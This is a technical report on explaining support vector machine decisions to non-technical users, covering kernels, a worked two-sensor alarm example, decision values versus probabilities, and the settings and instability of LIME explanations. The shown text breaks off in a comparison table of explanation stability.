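# Explaining support vector machine decisions to non-technical users: LIME, SHAP and rule extraction

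## What a support vector machine computes, with a small example

A support vector machine (SVM) is a machine learning method that sorts cases into two classes, such as faulty and normal, after training on examples with known classes. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, gave the method its standard form. An SVM can draw a curved boundary between the classes by comparing each new case with stored training examples. This comparison assigns the case to a class but doesn't give a reason that a person could read. Researchers have therefore developed separate methods, such as LIME, SHAP and rule extraction, to explain the result afterwards.

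Support vector machines are old by the standards of the field but still in use. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes SVMs and the related nearest-neighbour classifiers as widely relied on in science and industry, and often the best available choice for tabular data (one row per case, one column per measurement). It cites work that combines such classifiers with explanation methods to study faults in industrial bearings, and similar work in chemistry, finance and seismology. The people who must act on a model's output seldom trained it. They may be machine operators deciding whether to stop the line, loan officers deciding whether to refuse a loan, or fraud analysts deciding whether to block a payment. This report calls all of them operators, meaning anyone who must act on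 an SVM's output and has no training in machine learning.

Not every automated decision needs an explanation. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, observe that probably nobody asks for a detailed explanation of an approved loan, but people want the reasons as soon as a loan is refused. They add that banks have a legal duty to be able to explain a refusal. Aircraft collision avoidance systems have run for years without giving explanations, because engineers can describe the problem precisely and check that the system solves it. Where people do need an explanation, what counts as one depends on who is asking, and a formula that satisfies a statistician may not help a press operator. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, therefore define explainability relative to a given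 audience.

### The separating line and the margin

Suppose each case consists of two measurements, x₁ and x₂, so that it is a point on a sheet of graph paper. The simplest SVM, the linear one, computes

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

where training supplies the weights w₁ and w₂ and the offset b. The number f(x) is the decision value. Its sign gives the class, and the points where it equals zero form a straight line, the boundary between the classes. Anyone can read such a model: if w₁ is 2, each extra unit of x₁ raises the decision value by 2, whatever x₂ happens to be.

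When a straight line can separate the training examples, many lines usually can. A line that runs close to several examples is risky because similar new cases could easily land on the wrong side. SVM training picks the line that keeps the greatest distance from the nearest examples of both classes. The empty strip around this line is the margin. Each training example xᵢ (a whole point, with both its measurements) has a label yᵢ of +1 or −1, and the weights are scaled so that the nearest examples have decision values of exactly +1 and −1. The strip then has width 2/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ = √(w₁² + w₂²). Training therefore makes the strip as wide as possible by minimizing ½‖w‖² while keeping yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example.

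The examples on the edges of the strip are called support vectors because they "hold up" the separating plane, as Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Learning from Examples* explains. An engineer could delete all the other examples, retrain, and get the same line. The weights are a sum over training examples, w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where αᵢ is zero for every example except the support vectors. Keeping only the support vectors can make a model much smaller. Cortes and Vapnik report that on a real problem they can make up as little as 3% of the training set.

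Real data rarely separate cleanly. The main advance of the 1995 paper was a "soft margin", which lets some examples fall inside the strip or on the wrong side of the line. Each of these examples adds a penalty proportional to how far it strays, and a constant C sets the size of that penalty. A larger C gives a narrower strip and fewer errors on the training examples. C is also the maximum value of the weights αᵢ. A support vector with a weight below C sits exactly on the edge of the strip, while one whose weight equals C is inside the strip or on the wrong side of the line (Meilă, 2023, *Support Vector Machines and Kernel Machines*). Practitioners usually try several values of C and keep the one that does best on data held back from training.

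### Kernels

A straight line cannot separate two classes when one surrounds the other, or when each occupies two diagonally opposite corners of the graph. An old remedy is to compute extra features from the original ones, such as squares and products, and look for a straight boundary using all of them. That boundary is a curve when plotted on the original graph.

But the list grows very fast. SVMs can avoid computing it because training and prediction use the examples only through dot products of pairs (for two measurements, x·z = x₁z₁ + x₂z₂). For certain feature lists, a short formula gives the dot product of the long lists from the short ones. This formula is called a kernel, written K(x, z), and one can think of it as a score for how similar two examples are. According to KTH's *Lecture 10*, a set of slides from the Swedish university, with 100 measurements and all products up to the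 fifth degree, one dot product takes 103 operations with the kernel and 75 million without it.

With a kernel in place, the decision value becomes

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

The SVM compares the new case with each support vector, multiplies each similarity by that support vector's weight and label, sums the results and adds the offset b. The formula has a weight for each support vector but none for each measurement, so readers can't interpret it the way they interpret the linear version.

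Two kernels come up later in this report. The polynomial kernel for two examples x and z is (1 + x·z)ᵖ. With two measurements per example and p = 2, it corresponds to six features: a constant, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂, some of them multiplied by √2. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is exp(−γ‖x − z‖²), where ‖x − z‖² is the squared distance between the examples. It equals 1 when they coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and it corresponds to an infinitely long feature list. Many users get this kernel by default. NVIDIA's *SVC*, the documentation for an SVM that runs on the company's graphics processors, lists an RBF kernel and C = 1 as the default settings.

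The constant γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. *RBF SVM parameters*, a page in the manual of the Python library scikit-learn, describes it as the inverse of the radius within which a support vector has influence. Two examples that are two units apart have a similarity of 0.67 when γ is 0.1, 0.14 when γ is 0.5, and about 0.0003 when γ is 2. When γ is 2, each support vector affects only its immediate surroundings, and the boundary can break up into separate regions around single examples. A small γ gives a smoother boundary because distant support vectors still affect each decision.

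### A machine with two sensors

This invented example is small enough to solve by hand. A machine has a pressure sensor and a temperature sensor. Each reading is standardised by subtracting its average for the machine and dividing by its standard deviation, so 0 means "as usual" and 1 means one standard deviation above usual. The standardised pressure is x₁ and the standardised temperature is x₂. There are four training examples, one at each corner of a square. The correct label is +1 (alarm) when both readings deviate in the same direction and −1 (no alarm) when they deviate in opposite directions.

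No straight line can separate the points that should trigger an alarm from those that should not. For a linear SVM, f(1, 1) + f(−1, −1) and f(1, −1) + f(−1, 1) both equal 2b, because the weights cancel. But the first sum must be positive, since both of its points should trigger an alarm, and the second must be negative, since neither of its points should.

The quadratic kernel K(x, z) = (1 + x·z)² can do it. The dot product of a corner with itself is 2, which gives K = 9. With a neighbouring corner the dot product is 0 and K = 1. With the opposite corner it is −2, and K = (−1)² = 1 again. Training an SVM with a kernel means finding the weights αᵢ, none of them negative, that maximise

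Σ αᵢ − ½ Σ Σ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)

subject to Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. Write α₁ for the weight of (1, 1), α₂ for that of (−1, −1), and α₃ and α₄ for the two corners without an alarm. Setting the derivative with respect to α₁ to zero gives

9α₁ + α₂ − α₃ − α₄ = 1

and the other three corners give equations of the same shape. If all four weights are equal, each equation reduces to 8α = 1, so every α is 1/8. Equal weights also satisfy the constraint, since two labels are positive and two negative. The maximum is unique, so this is the answer, provided C is at least 1/8 and the ceiling does not interfere. All four examples are support vectors.

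Substituting the weights into the decision function gives

f(x) = ⅛ [(1 + x₁ + x₂)² + (1 − x₁ − x₂)² − (1 + x₁ − x₂)² − (1 − x₁ + x₂)²] + b

The first two squares add up to 2 + 2(x₁ + x₂)² and the last two to 2 + 2(x₁ − x₂)². Their difference is 8x₁x₂, so the sum over support vectors is simply x₁x₂. At the corner (1, 1) this already equals the label, 1, which leaves b = 0. The whole SVM comes down to

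f(x) = x₁ · x₂

Zhang (2024), in *Reproducing Kernels*, solves the same problem with the labels swapped and gets the same weights of 1/8 and f = −x₁x₂. Meilă uses the original labels and gets f = x₁x₂ differently, by adding the product x₁x₂ by hand as a third feature and drawing a flat boundary in the resulting three dimensions.

From here on, the case to explain is (1, 1), where pressure and temperature are both one standard deviation above usual. Its decision value is 1, so the alarm sounds.

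| Support vector (pressure, temperature) | Label | Similarity to (1, 1) | Contribution to f(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +1 | 9 | +9/8 |
| (−1, −1) | +1 | 1 | +1/8 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 1 | −1/8 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | −1/8 |
| Sum | | | 1 |

The short formula would help the person standing at the machine more than anything in the table, which would not help them at all. The example is this small so that anyone can check an explanation of the alarm against x₁ · x₂. A real SVM with hundreds of support vectors offers no such simple check. The case is awkward because, of the six features behind the quadratic kernel, the trained SVM gives weight only to the product. High pressure is therefore a reason for an alarm when the temperature is high and a reason against one when it is low.

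With an RBF kernel, the alarm sounds in the same two quadrants, but the decision values differ. If γ = 0.5 and C is high enough not to limit the weights, each of the four weights is about 1.34, b is again 0, and f(1, 1) is still 1. When both readings rise to 3, the quadratic SVM's decision value rises to 9, while the RBF version's drops to about 0.02 because the case is now far from every stored example. So an operator should not take the size of a decision value as a measure of the fault's severity. Nor is it a probability; scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines* states that SVMs do not provide those directly.

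### The vocabulary of explanation

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision that a separate method produces after training, rather than one people can read directly from the model. A local explanation covers one decision, such as the alarm at (1, 1), while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all cases. A statement can be true locally but false globally. For example, a rise in pressure raises the decision value near (1, 1) but lowers it near (−1, −1).

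An attribution gives each input feature a signed number for its share in one decision. For the alarm, it gives one number for pressure and one for temperature, so an attribution method has to divide their product between them. A surrogate is a simple model, such as a linear formula or a short decision tree, fitted to imitate the SVM, either near one case or across all inputs.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of a case, records the SVM's output for each, and fits a small linear surrogate to the results. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) attributes the output to the features by averaging how much it changes when each feature is added to different combinations of the others, a game-theory method for sharing credit. Rule extraction turns a trained SVM into if-then statements. For this machine, the first might be "if pressure and temperature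 are both above usual, sound the alarm".

Any of these can go wrong, so there are three properties to check. Fidelity is how closely a surrogate or a set of rules reproduces the SVM's outputs. Faithfulness is whether the features an explanation ranks high really drive those outputs, which is close to what Bley and colleagues call the accuracy of an explanation. Stability is how little an explanation changes from one run to the next or when the case changes slightly.

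People easily confuse fidelity with faithfulness. Suppose the machine had a second thermometer that always agreed with the first but wasn't connected to the SVM. A rule that used only pressure and the second thermometer could match every SVM alarm, and so have perfect fidelity, while naming a sensor that plays no part in the decision. An operator who trusted that rule would inspect the wrong instrument.

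## Why a kernel SVM cannot be read directly, and which output to explain

A linear SVM hardly needs a separate explanation method, because its weights already give the effect of each measurement on the decision value. The weights depend on the units of the measurements. Because SVM training is sensitive to scale, scikit-learn's documentation strongly recommends rescaling the measurements first, for example by standardising them. A weight of 2 on a standardised temperature adds 2 to the decision value per standard deviation. If one standard deviation is 5 degrees, each extra degree adds 0.4. An engineer should convert the weight to this per-degree figure before showing it to someone who reads the temperature in degrees.

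Even in the right units, the largest weight need not belong to the measurement that settles a particular case. Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues (2024), in *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option*, give an example with two features that both range from 0 to 1:

f(x) = −0.8x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.05

The weight of x₂ is two and a half times as large as that of x₁. When x₁ = 0.0526 and x₂ = 0.3, f is about 0.61 and the class is +1. If x₁ stays fixed and x₂ drops to 0, f is still positive at 0.008, so no permitted value of x₂ can change the class. If x₂ stays fixed and x₁ rises to 1, f falls to −0.15 and the class changes. The value of x₁ is therefore enough to determine the class in this case, even though x₂ has the larger weight.

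Multiplying each weight by its measurement gives a very different impression, since x₂ contributes 0.6 to the decision value and x₁ only −0.04. Both accounts are correct, but they explain different things. The products show how the decision value arose, while Rocha Filho and colleagues look for feature values that guarantee the class whatever values the other features take, which logicians call a sufficient reason. The guarantee is fragile here because it fails if x₁ exceeds 0.0625 or if x₂ can go even slightly below 0.

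### What a kernel adds to the difficulty

With a nonlinear kernel, an SVM no longer has one weight per measurement. According to scikit-learn's reference page, its SVM classifier provides feature weights only when the kernel is linear. For a polynomial kernel, an engineer can recover weights by multiplying out the formula, but they belong to derived features, such as squares and products of measurements. With 100 measurements and a quadratic kernel, there are 5,151 derived features, 4,950 of which are products of two different measurements. Pressure would appear in 99 of those products, each with its own weight, so no single number describes its effect.

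A feature's effect may even change sign. In the machine with two sensors, raising the pressure by one unit changes the decision value by x₂, which is positive when the temperature is above usual and negative when it is below. Averaged over the four corners, the effects of pressure and temperature are both zero, so an engineer who looked only at averages would conclude that neither sensor matters.

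Effects also depend on context in real data. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) trained a Gaussian process classifier to predict whether chemical compounds cause mutations. Like the SVM, it uses a kernel, but it outputs probabilities. The data described each of 6,512 compounds by its counts of 142 molecular substructures. For 4,512 test compounds, the researchers calculated how a small increase in each count would change the predicted probability. Among compounds with epoxide groups, a small increase in the epoxide count would raise the probability for almost all non-steroids but slightly lower it for almost all steroids. Chemists already knew that epoxides do not have their usual effect in steroids, so the classifier had probably learned something real. A single global weight for epoxides would have hidden this difference.

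The RBF kernel makes even a complete list of weights impossible. For one measurement x and a support vector at z, the kernel expands to

exp(−γ(x − z)²) = exp(−γx²) · exp(−γz²) · [1 + 2γxz + (2γxz)²/2! + (2γxz)³/3! + …]

Each power of x in the series is a separate derived feature, and there are infinitely many of them. With two measurements, x₁ and x₂, every derived feature includes the factor exp(−γ(x₁² + x₂²)), so even a feature that otherwise contains only powers of x₁ changes when x₂ does.

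Another approach is to turn the weights back into an example that a person can look at, but with a kernel this usually can't be done exactly. A linear SVM has one weight per measurement, so if the cases are photographs, an engineer can display the weights as a picture. With a kernel, the engineer would have to find a case whose derived features equal or nearly equal the weights, which mathematicians call the pre-image problem.

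The two-sensor machine shows why. Of the six derived features of its quadratic kernel, the trained SVM uses only the product, √2x₁x₂, with a weight of 1/√2. No pair of readings can match the full set of weights, since the constant feature is always 1 and its weight is 0. The squared distance between the weights and the derived features of a case is

(1 + x₁² + x₂²)² − 2x₁x₂ + ½

and it is smallest at x₁ = x₂ = 0. So the closest match to the weights is a machine on which both readings are exactly as usual. Its decision value is 0, which makes it useless as a picture of an alarm.

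An operator could look at the support vectors, which are real cases, but most of them tend to be borderline because training gives zero weight to correctly classified examples well away from the boundary. Suppose one sensor gave normal readings of 0, 0.5 and 1 and faulty readings of 2, 3 and 4. A linear SVM with a large C keeps only the examples at 1 and 2, and its formula is f(x) = 2x − 3. An operator who used these two examples to learn what a fault looks like would see only the mildest fault and the normal reading closest to it.

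The support vectors with the maximum weight, C, can be even worse examples, because some of those on the wrong side of the boundary may be mislabeled. An RBF kernel with a large γ can turn most of the training set into support vectors, including typical cases. The operator then has a long list of examples and no indication of which are typical.

### Saturation and misleading slopes

Even without usable weights, an engineer can measure how fast f changes when one reading changes slightly. This rate is the slope for that reading, and the slopes for all the readings form the gradient. The slopes equal the weights in a linear SVM, but in an RBF SVM they can give the wrong direction for a reading's effect.

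One sensor and two training examples are enough to see this. Let the correct label be +1 (alarm) at x = 1 and −1 (no alarm) at x = −1, and let γ = 1 and C = 1. Both training examples then get a weight of 1, b is 0, and

f(x) = exp(−(x − 1)²) − exp(−(x + 1)²)

| Reading x | Decision value f(x) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.47 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.37 | −0.74 |
| 3 | 0.02 | −0.07 |

The boundary is at a reading of 0, and the decision value f is above zero for every positive reading, however high, so all of them trigger the alarm. But the slope of f is negative at a reading of 2. An operator who took the slope as a reason would wrongly conclude that the high reading counts against an alarm and that an even higher one might stop it. The reading has to fall below 0 to stop the alarm, and as it falls from 2 to 1, f first goes up.

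At a reading of 1, where the model's alarm is clearest, the slope is only a twentieth of what it is at the boundary. The decision value barely changes with the sensor reading there, although the sensor is the only possible reason for the alarm. This flattening, called saturation, also affects the RBF version (γ = 0.5) of the two-sensor machine. When both readings are 2, the decision value is 0.47 and both slopes are −0.46, so a small rise in either reading weakens the alarm.

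Baehrens and colleagues described the problem for an RBF SVM with two clusters of examples on a line. They write that f tends to zero outside the clusters, which makes the slope point to the wrong side at both ends. Their formula includes an offset b, so f actually tends to b, which matters whenever b is not zero. If b were −0.1 in the one-sensor example, the alarm would stop sounding at readings above about 2.5. A dangerously high reading would be classed as normal because no stored example was similar enough to outweigh the offset. Here, telling an operator that the model has no similar examples is more useful than any ranking of sensors.

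Bley and colleagues (2025) also report that an RBF SVM's output forms peaks and troughs near the training data, and that its gradient often does not point towards the decision boundary. They remove the saturation by rewriting the SVM as a neural network with the same boundary.

The remedy from 2009 was a smoother stand-in for the SVM. Baehrens and colleagues first labelled the training examples with the classes the SVM gave them. They then estimated the probability of a class at any point from its share of the nearby examples, with closer examples counting for more. If closeness in the one-sensor example is measured by the same kernel, the estimated probability of an alarm is

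exp(−(x − 1)²) / [exp(−(x − 1)²) + exp(−(x + 1)²)] = 1/(1 + exp(−4x))

This curve rises everywhere, so its slope at a reading of 2 has the correct sign. But the slope is only about 0.001, so the operator can tell the direction of the effect but almost nothing about how much the reading matters.

The researchers tried the method on an RBF SVM that tells handwritten twos from eights, using 100 images for training and another 100 for testing. The stand-in disagreed with the SVM on 2% of the test images. The gradients often picked out the strokes that would have to be added to a two to make it an eight. But when the researchers changed the images step by step in the direction of the gradient, some never turned into the other digit. The researchers inspected the results themselves and did not test whether anyone else understood the pictures.

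The stand-in's slope can also miss a measurement that matters. In the middle of a cluster that lies between two clusters of the other class, the slope is zero even though moving left or right makes the current class less likely. Baehrens and colleagues suggest looking at the curvature there, which can identify the measurement that matters but not whether it should go up or down. Where the probability is completely flat, neither slope nor curvature helps.

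### Class, decision value or probability

Before running any explanation method, an engineer has to decide which of the SVM's outputs to explain. The operator acts on the class, but the class stays the same almost everywhere and changes only at the boundary. For the alarm at (1, 1), moving the pressure up or down by half a standard deviation leaves the class unchanged, so a method that relies on small changes would show no effect. The class also doesn't distinguish an alarm with a decision value of 0.01 from one with a decision value of 3. It is better suited to explanations of what would have to change for the alarm to stop.

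The decision value registers small changes, and the SVM calculates it directly. Its main weakness is having no natural unit. For a linear SVM, dividing f by ‖w‖ gives the distance to the boundary, which is 0.61/2.15, or about 0.28, in the example from Rocha Filho and colleagues. A kernel SVM has a corresponding distance, but it lies in the space of derived features, so nobody can convert it into degrees or bars.

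A probability is more familiar. The usual way to get one from an SVM is Platt scaling, which Platt published in 1999. It passes the decision value through an S-shaped curve:

p = 1/(1 + exp(A·f + B))

p is the estimated probability of class +1, and A and B come from fitting this curve to the decision values of examples with known classes. A is normally negative, so p rises with f. The decision values should come from examples the SVM did not train on, because its decision values for its own training examples tend to look too good. Software therefore splits the training data into parts, usually five, and scores each part with an SVM trained on the others.

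If A = −2 and B = 0, decision values of 0, 1 and 2 give probabilities of 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. The first unit of f adds 0.38 to the probability and the second adds only 0.10. Suppose f starts at 0 and two features each add 1 to it, independently of each other. Whichever feature the engineer counts first gets 0.38 of the probability, and the other gets 0.10. A method can average over both orders, but each feature's effect on the probability still depends on the other feature, even though their effects on f are independent.

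Explaining the probability instead of the decision value f also changes comparisons between cases. Lowering f from 1 to 0 reduces the probability by 0.38, while lowering it from 3 to 2 reduces it by about 0.015. A sensor that contributes one unit to f in both cases would therefore seem about 25 times as important in the first.

Log-odds avoid this distortion. They are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and rearranging Platt's formula gives

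log(p/(1 − p)) = −A·f − B

With the constants above, the log-odds are 2f. If a method's attributions scale with the output, its attributions for the log-odds are those for f multiplied by −A. For example, if pressure contributes 0.5 to the decision value, it contributes 1 to the log-odds. B only moves the starting point. The ranking of the features and the relative sizes of their attributions stay the same, so explaining the log-odds instead of f only changes the scale.

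Explaining the probability can still make sense. A fraud analyst who weighs the cost of blocking a genuine payment against the cost of missing a fraud needs a probability, and a change from 0.98 to 0.99 may not affect that choice. But saturation can make the probability a poor estimate. When both readings of the two-sensor machine rise to 3, the RBF version's decision value is about 0.02, which these constants turn into a probability of 0.51. The operator would see roughly even odds, although the machine is further from normal than in any training example.

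### How current software produces probabilities

The probability can even contradict the class. If A = −2 and B = 0.4, a case with f = 0.1 has a positive decision value, so the alarm sounds. But its probability is 1/(1 + exp(0.2)), or 0.45, which suggests no alarm. The curve crosses 0.5 at f = 0.2, while the SVM switches class at f = 0.

scikit-learn warns users about exactly this: its SVM classifier may put a case in the positive class while giving it a probability below 0.5, and the reverse can happen as well. The manual adds that Platt's method has known theoretical problems and is slow on large datasets. Shuffling the data for the probability estimates also brings in a random element that the decision values do not have, so the probabilities can differ between runs unless the user fixes the random seed. The reference page warns that probabilities from very small datasets are meaningless.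 That would include the four training examples of the two-sensor machine, and the constants used here are only for illustration.

Engineers used to get these probabilities by turning on the classifier's `probability` option. scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026) deprecates that option because it is unsafe when a program runs several calculations at once, and version 1.11 will remove it. scikit-learn recommends wrapping the classifier in `CalibratedClassifierCV` with `ensemble=False` instead. The wrapper then predicts from one SVM trained on all the data, which, according to scikit-learn, is also how the old option worked.

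The change does not remove the possible conflict. The wrapper predicts the class with the highest probability, which can differ from the original classifier's prediction, according to scikit-learn's documentation. In the example with f = 0.1, the wrapper would report no alarm with a probability of 0.55, while the SVM inside it would sound the alarm. The wrapper's class and probability now agree, but an explanation of the SVM's decision value could justify an alarm that the operator never received.

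The explanation software may also restrict the choice. Hadji Misheva, Hirsa and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI in Credit Risk Management*, trained several models, including an RBF SVM, on loans from the American platform Lending Club. The LIME software they used required probabilities. It ran successfully with the built-in probability option, but not when they passed the decision values through an S-shaped curve themselves. Both methods produce numbers between 0 and 1, so the failure was probably a programming problem rather than a limit of LIME. If a home-made curve isn't fitted to data, its probabilities also depend on arbitrary choices of A and B. With B = 0, a decision value of 1 becomes a probability of 0.73 if A = −1 and 0.88 if A = −2, and the SVM itself provides no way to tell which is more accurate.

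scikit-learn's guidance is to use the decision value rather than probabilities when only the ranking of cases or a rough degree of confidence matters. The decision value is also a sensible default for attributions, as long as the operator sees the class given by the sign of f. If the operator sees the wrapper's class instead, the engineer should explain the wrapper's log-odds, which are zero exactly where that class changes.

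## Producing a LIME explanation

LIME needs nothing from an SVM except its outputs. When it fits its linear surrogate to the altered copies of a case, the copies closest to the case count most, and the surrogate's coefficients are the attribution. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, who introduced the method, define the explanation of a case x as the simple model g that minimises

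Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the altered copies z. Here f(z) is the output of the model being explained, and πₓ(z) is a weight that shrinks as z gets farther from x. The term Ω(g) penalizes complexity in g. In the paper's version, g is linear and the penalty is infinite if g uses more than K features, so the explanation lists at most K.

### The steps and their default settings

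For tabular data, LIME takes six steps. The settings below are the defaults in the documentation of the LIME software package.

1. Draw 5,000 artificial cases. Each feature gets a random value from a normal distribution with that feature's average and standard deviation in the training data.
2. Ask the SVM for its output on each artificial case.
3. Give each artificial case the weight exp(−d²/2w²), where d is its distance from the case to explain, measured in standard deviations. The kernel width w is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features.
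4. Select at most ten features.
5. Fit a linear formula to the weighted outputs by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients.
6. Report the coefficients, largest first, together with R², the share of the weighted variation in the SVM's output that the formula reproduces.

The kernel in step 3 is part of LIME and is unrelated to the SVM's kernel, although both are often bell-shaped.

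If the user asks for more than six features, step 4 first fits a formula with all the features, then keeps those with the largest product of coefficient and value. If the measurements are standardised, one that is exactly average has a product of zero, so LIME will drop it however much the SVM depends on it.

The LIME software takes probabilities from a classifier and the predicted number from a regression model. An engineer who wants to explain the SVM's decision value can therefore set the mode to regression and pass in the SVM's decision function.

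The software also sorts continuous measurements into bins by default, using the quartiles of the training data. The linear formula then contains only yes-or-no features, such as "pressure is above 0.67", which are easy to read but can be misleading. Hadji Misheva and colleagues used LIME to explain why a tree-based model expected a borrower to repay a loan. One reason was that total payments of $18,127.90 exceeded $13,550.68, which they describe as a value the model used for its decision. With the default settings, that figure would be a quartile of the training data, and the model may never have used it. A loan officer's advice to exceed it could therefore be useless to a customer.

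### A text classifier that relied on header words

For text, Ribeiro and colleagues treat each word as a feature that is either present or absent, and make the altered copies by deleting random words. A word gets a large coefficient if deleting it changes the output a lot. They choose the K words with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then refit the formula using only those words.

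"Why Should I Trust You?: Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier" applies LIME to an SVM with an RBF kernel that sorted internet newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The SVM classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, but the explanation for one post listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are typical of message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

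That one word could determine the class of only about a fifth of the posts, so the SVM must have used other cues. Some were no better, such as the names of frequent posters, which the classifier used once the headers were removed.

To measure how much the misleading words mattered, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the SVM on 819 new web pages from each class. It classified 57.3% of them correctly, where guessing would get 50%. They also trained a second SVM after removing many of the misleading words by hand. Its accuracy was lower on the newsgroup posts, at 88.6%, but higher on the new pages, at 69.0%. Lay users who saw the explanations could usually identify the second SVM as the better one, which an engineer would have missed by comparing only the newsgroup scores.

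This is good evidence that LIME can expose a bad model, because both the word counts and the new pages supported its explanation of the SVM. Anyone can see that "Posting" is a poor reason to call somebody an atheist, but few people could spot an equally bad reason in a list of vibration frequencies.

The paper also tested LIME on two kinds of model whose important words were known, decision trees and sparse logistic regressions, each using at most ten words per document. LIME found more than 90% of the important words, while the gradient method of Baehrens and colleagues found far fewer. The test didn't include an SVM, for which nobody has a list of the important words.

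### Explaining the alarm at (1, 1)

The two-sensor machine has a known decision value, f(x) = x₁ · x₂. Suppose LIME explains this value at (1, 1) without binning or the ridge penalty, using samples from a standard normal distribution.

Multiplying that distribution by the weights gives another normal distribution. In it, each reading has the average

μ = 1/(1 + w²)

and the variance w²/(1 + w²). The SVM's formula can be rewritten around this average:

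x₁x₂ = μx₁ + μx₂ − μ² + (x₁ − μ)(x₂ − μ)

The last term is uncorrelated with either reading, so a linear fit can't capture any of it. The remaining terms form LIME's formula, in which pressure and temperature both have the coefficient μ.

| Kernel width w | Coefficient of each reading | LIME formula's value at (1, 1) | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 97% |
| 1.06 (default) | 0.47 | 0.72 | 46% |
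| 3 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 2% |

The default coefficients are less than half the slope of f at (1, 1), which is 1 for both readings, because LIME draws its samples around the average training case. At the default width, the centre of the weighted samples is (0.47, 0.47), less than halfway from the average case to the alarm.

The software has an option to draw samples around the case itself. Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025) prefer this approach in *Green LIME* because distant samples get almost no weight. The textbook chapter *LIME and Neighborhood* also describes local sampling as a possible alternative. In the example, this option makes both coefficients exactly 1 at every width and raises the share of variance explained at the default width to 79%. The width would still matter with a more complicated SVM, but the option removes an error unrelated to the SVM.

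Neither version shows the operator that high pressure is a reason for an alarm only because the temperature is also high, since a linear formula can't represent such a combination. The low R² is the only sign that something is missing, and an operator who is shown just two equal bars doesn't see it. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate of how well the formula fits.

Binning makes the explanation even less specific. If the readings follow a normal distribution, a standardised pressure of 1 falls in the top quarter, above 0.67. At the default width, "pressure is above 0.67" and "temperature is above 0.67" then each get a coefficient of about 0.26. An alarm with both readings at 0.7 gets the same explanation as one with both at 3, although their decision values are 0.49 and 9.

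The default width also grows with the number of features. If the machine had 28 more sensors that the SVM ignored, the width would rise to 4.1, and the coefficients of pressure and temperature would fall to 0.056. The centre of the weighted samples would be only 6% of the way from the average case to the alarm, so the explanation would hardly be local.

### When the kernel width reverses the answer

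Changing LIME's kernel width can even turn a reason for an alarm into a reason against it. In the RBF version of the machine (γ = 0.5), when both readings are 2, the decision value has a slope of −0.46 for each reading because it is already falling back towards zero. With unbinned samples around the training average, LIME gives each reading a coefficient of 0.25 at the default width and −0.23 at half that width.

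Both numbers describe the SVM correctly. The negative one means that a slightly higher reading would lower the decision value, and the positive one means that, over a wider range, high readings go with alarms. An operator who wants to know why the alarm sounded needs the positive one, so a narrower neighbourhood isn't always better for an SVM with an RBF kernel. However, the operator sees only one of the numbers and can't tell which it is.

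Such reversals also happen with real data. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, on 80% of a set of 1,000 German credit records with 20 features each. They ran LIME on the remaining records with a standard width and again with half that width, and one in five coefficients changed sign.

*OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) searches for the largest width at which R² meets a target, such as 0.9. For the alarm at (1, 1), with samples around the training average, this gives a width of 0.43 and coefficients of 0.84. The engineer still has to choose the target, but a target for R² is easier to defend than a width.

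They also warn against the ridge penalty. Ridge regression is meant for noisy data, and the SVM's outputs contain no noise. At small widths the samples have so little weight that the penalty pushes the coefficients towards zero. In the two-sensor example, the coefficients at a width of 0.1 should be 0.99, but with 5,000 samples and the default penalty of 1 they are about 0.15. An engineer who narrows the width to get a more local explanation should therefore turn the penalty off.

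LIME can produce unrealistic samples at any width because it draws each feature separately, ignoring correlations between them. Suppose pressure and temperature had a correlation of 0.9. They would deviate in opposite directions in about 14% of real cases, but in half of LIME's samples. At the default width, samples with the real correlation would raise the coefficients from 0.47 to 0.63. With an RBF kernel, many of the unrealistic samples would also be far from all training examples, where the SVM's output carries little information about the machine.

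### Different answers from repeated runs

Because the samples are random, two runs on the same case can give different explanations. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) calls explanations stable when repeated runs under the same conditions give statistically equal results. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examined several sources of uncertainty, which later work lists as random sampling, the choice of settings and variation in the model itself.

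Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, measured how sampling affects LIME's explanations of an RBF SVM. They trained the SVM to tell benign from malignant breast tumours using 30 features, and it was right on more than 90% of the test cases. They then explained one randomly chosen case 20 times, with 1,000 samples each time, and compared the lists of top features using the Jaccard index. This index is the number of features two lists share divided by the number of distinct features across both, so it is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common.

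| Features in the list | SVM, LIME | SVM, S-LIME | Random forest, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

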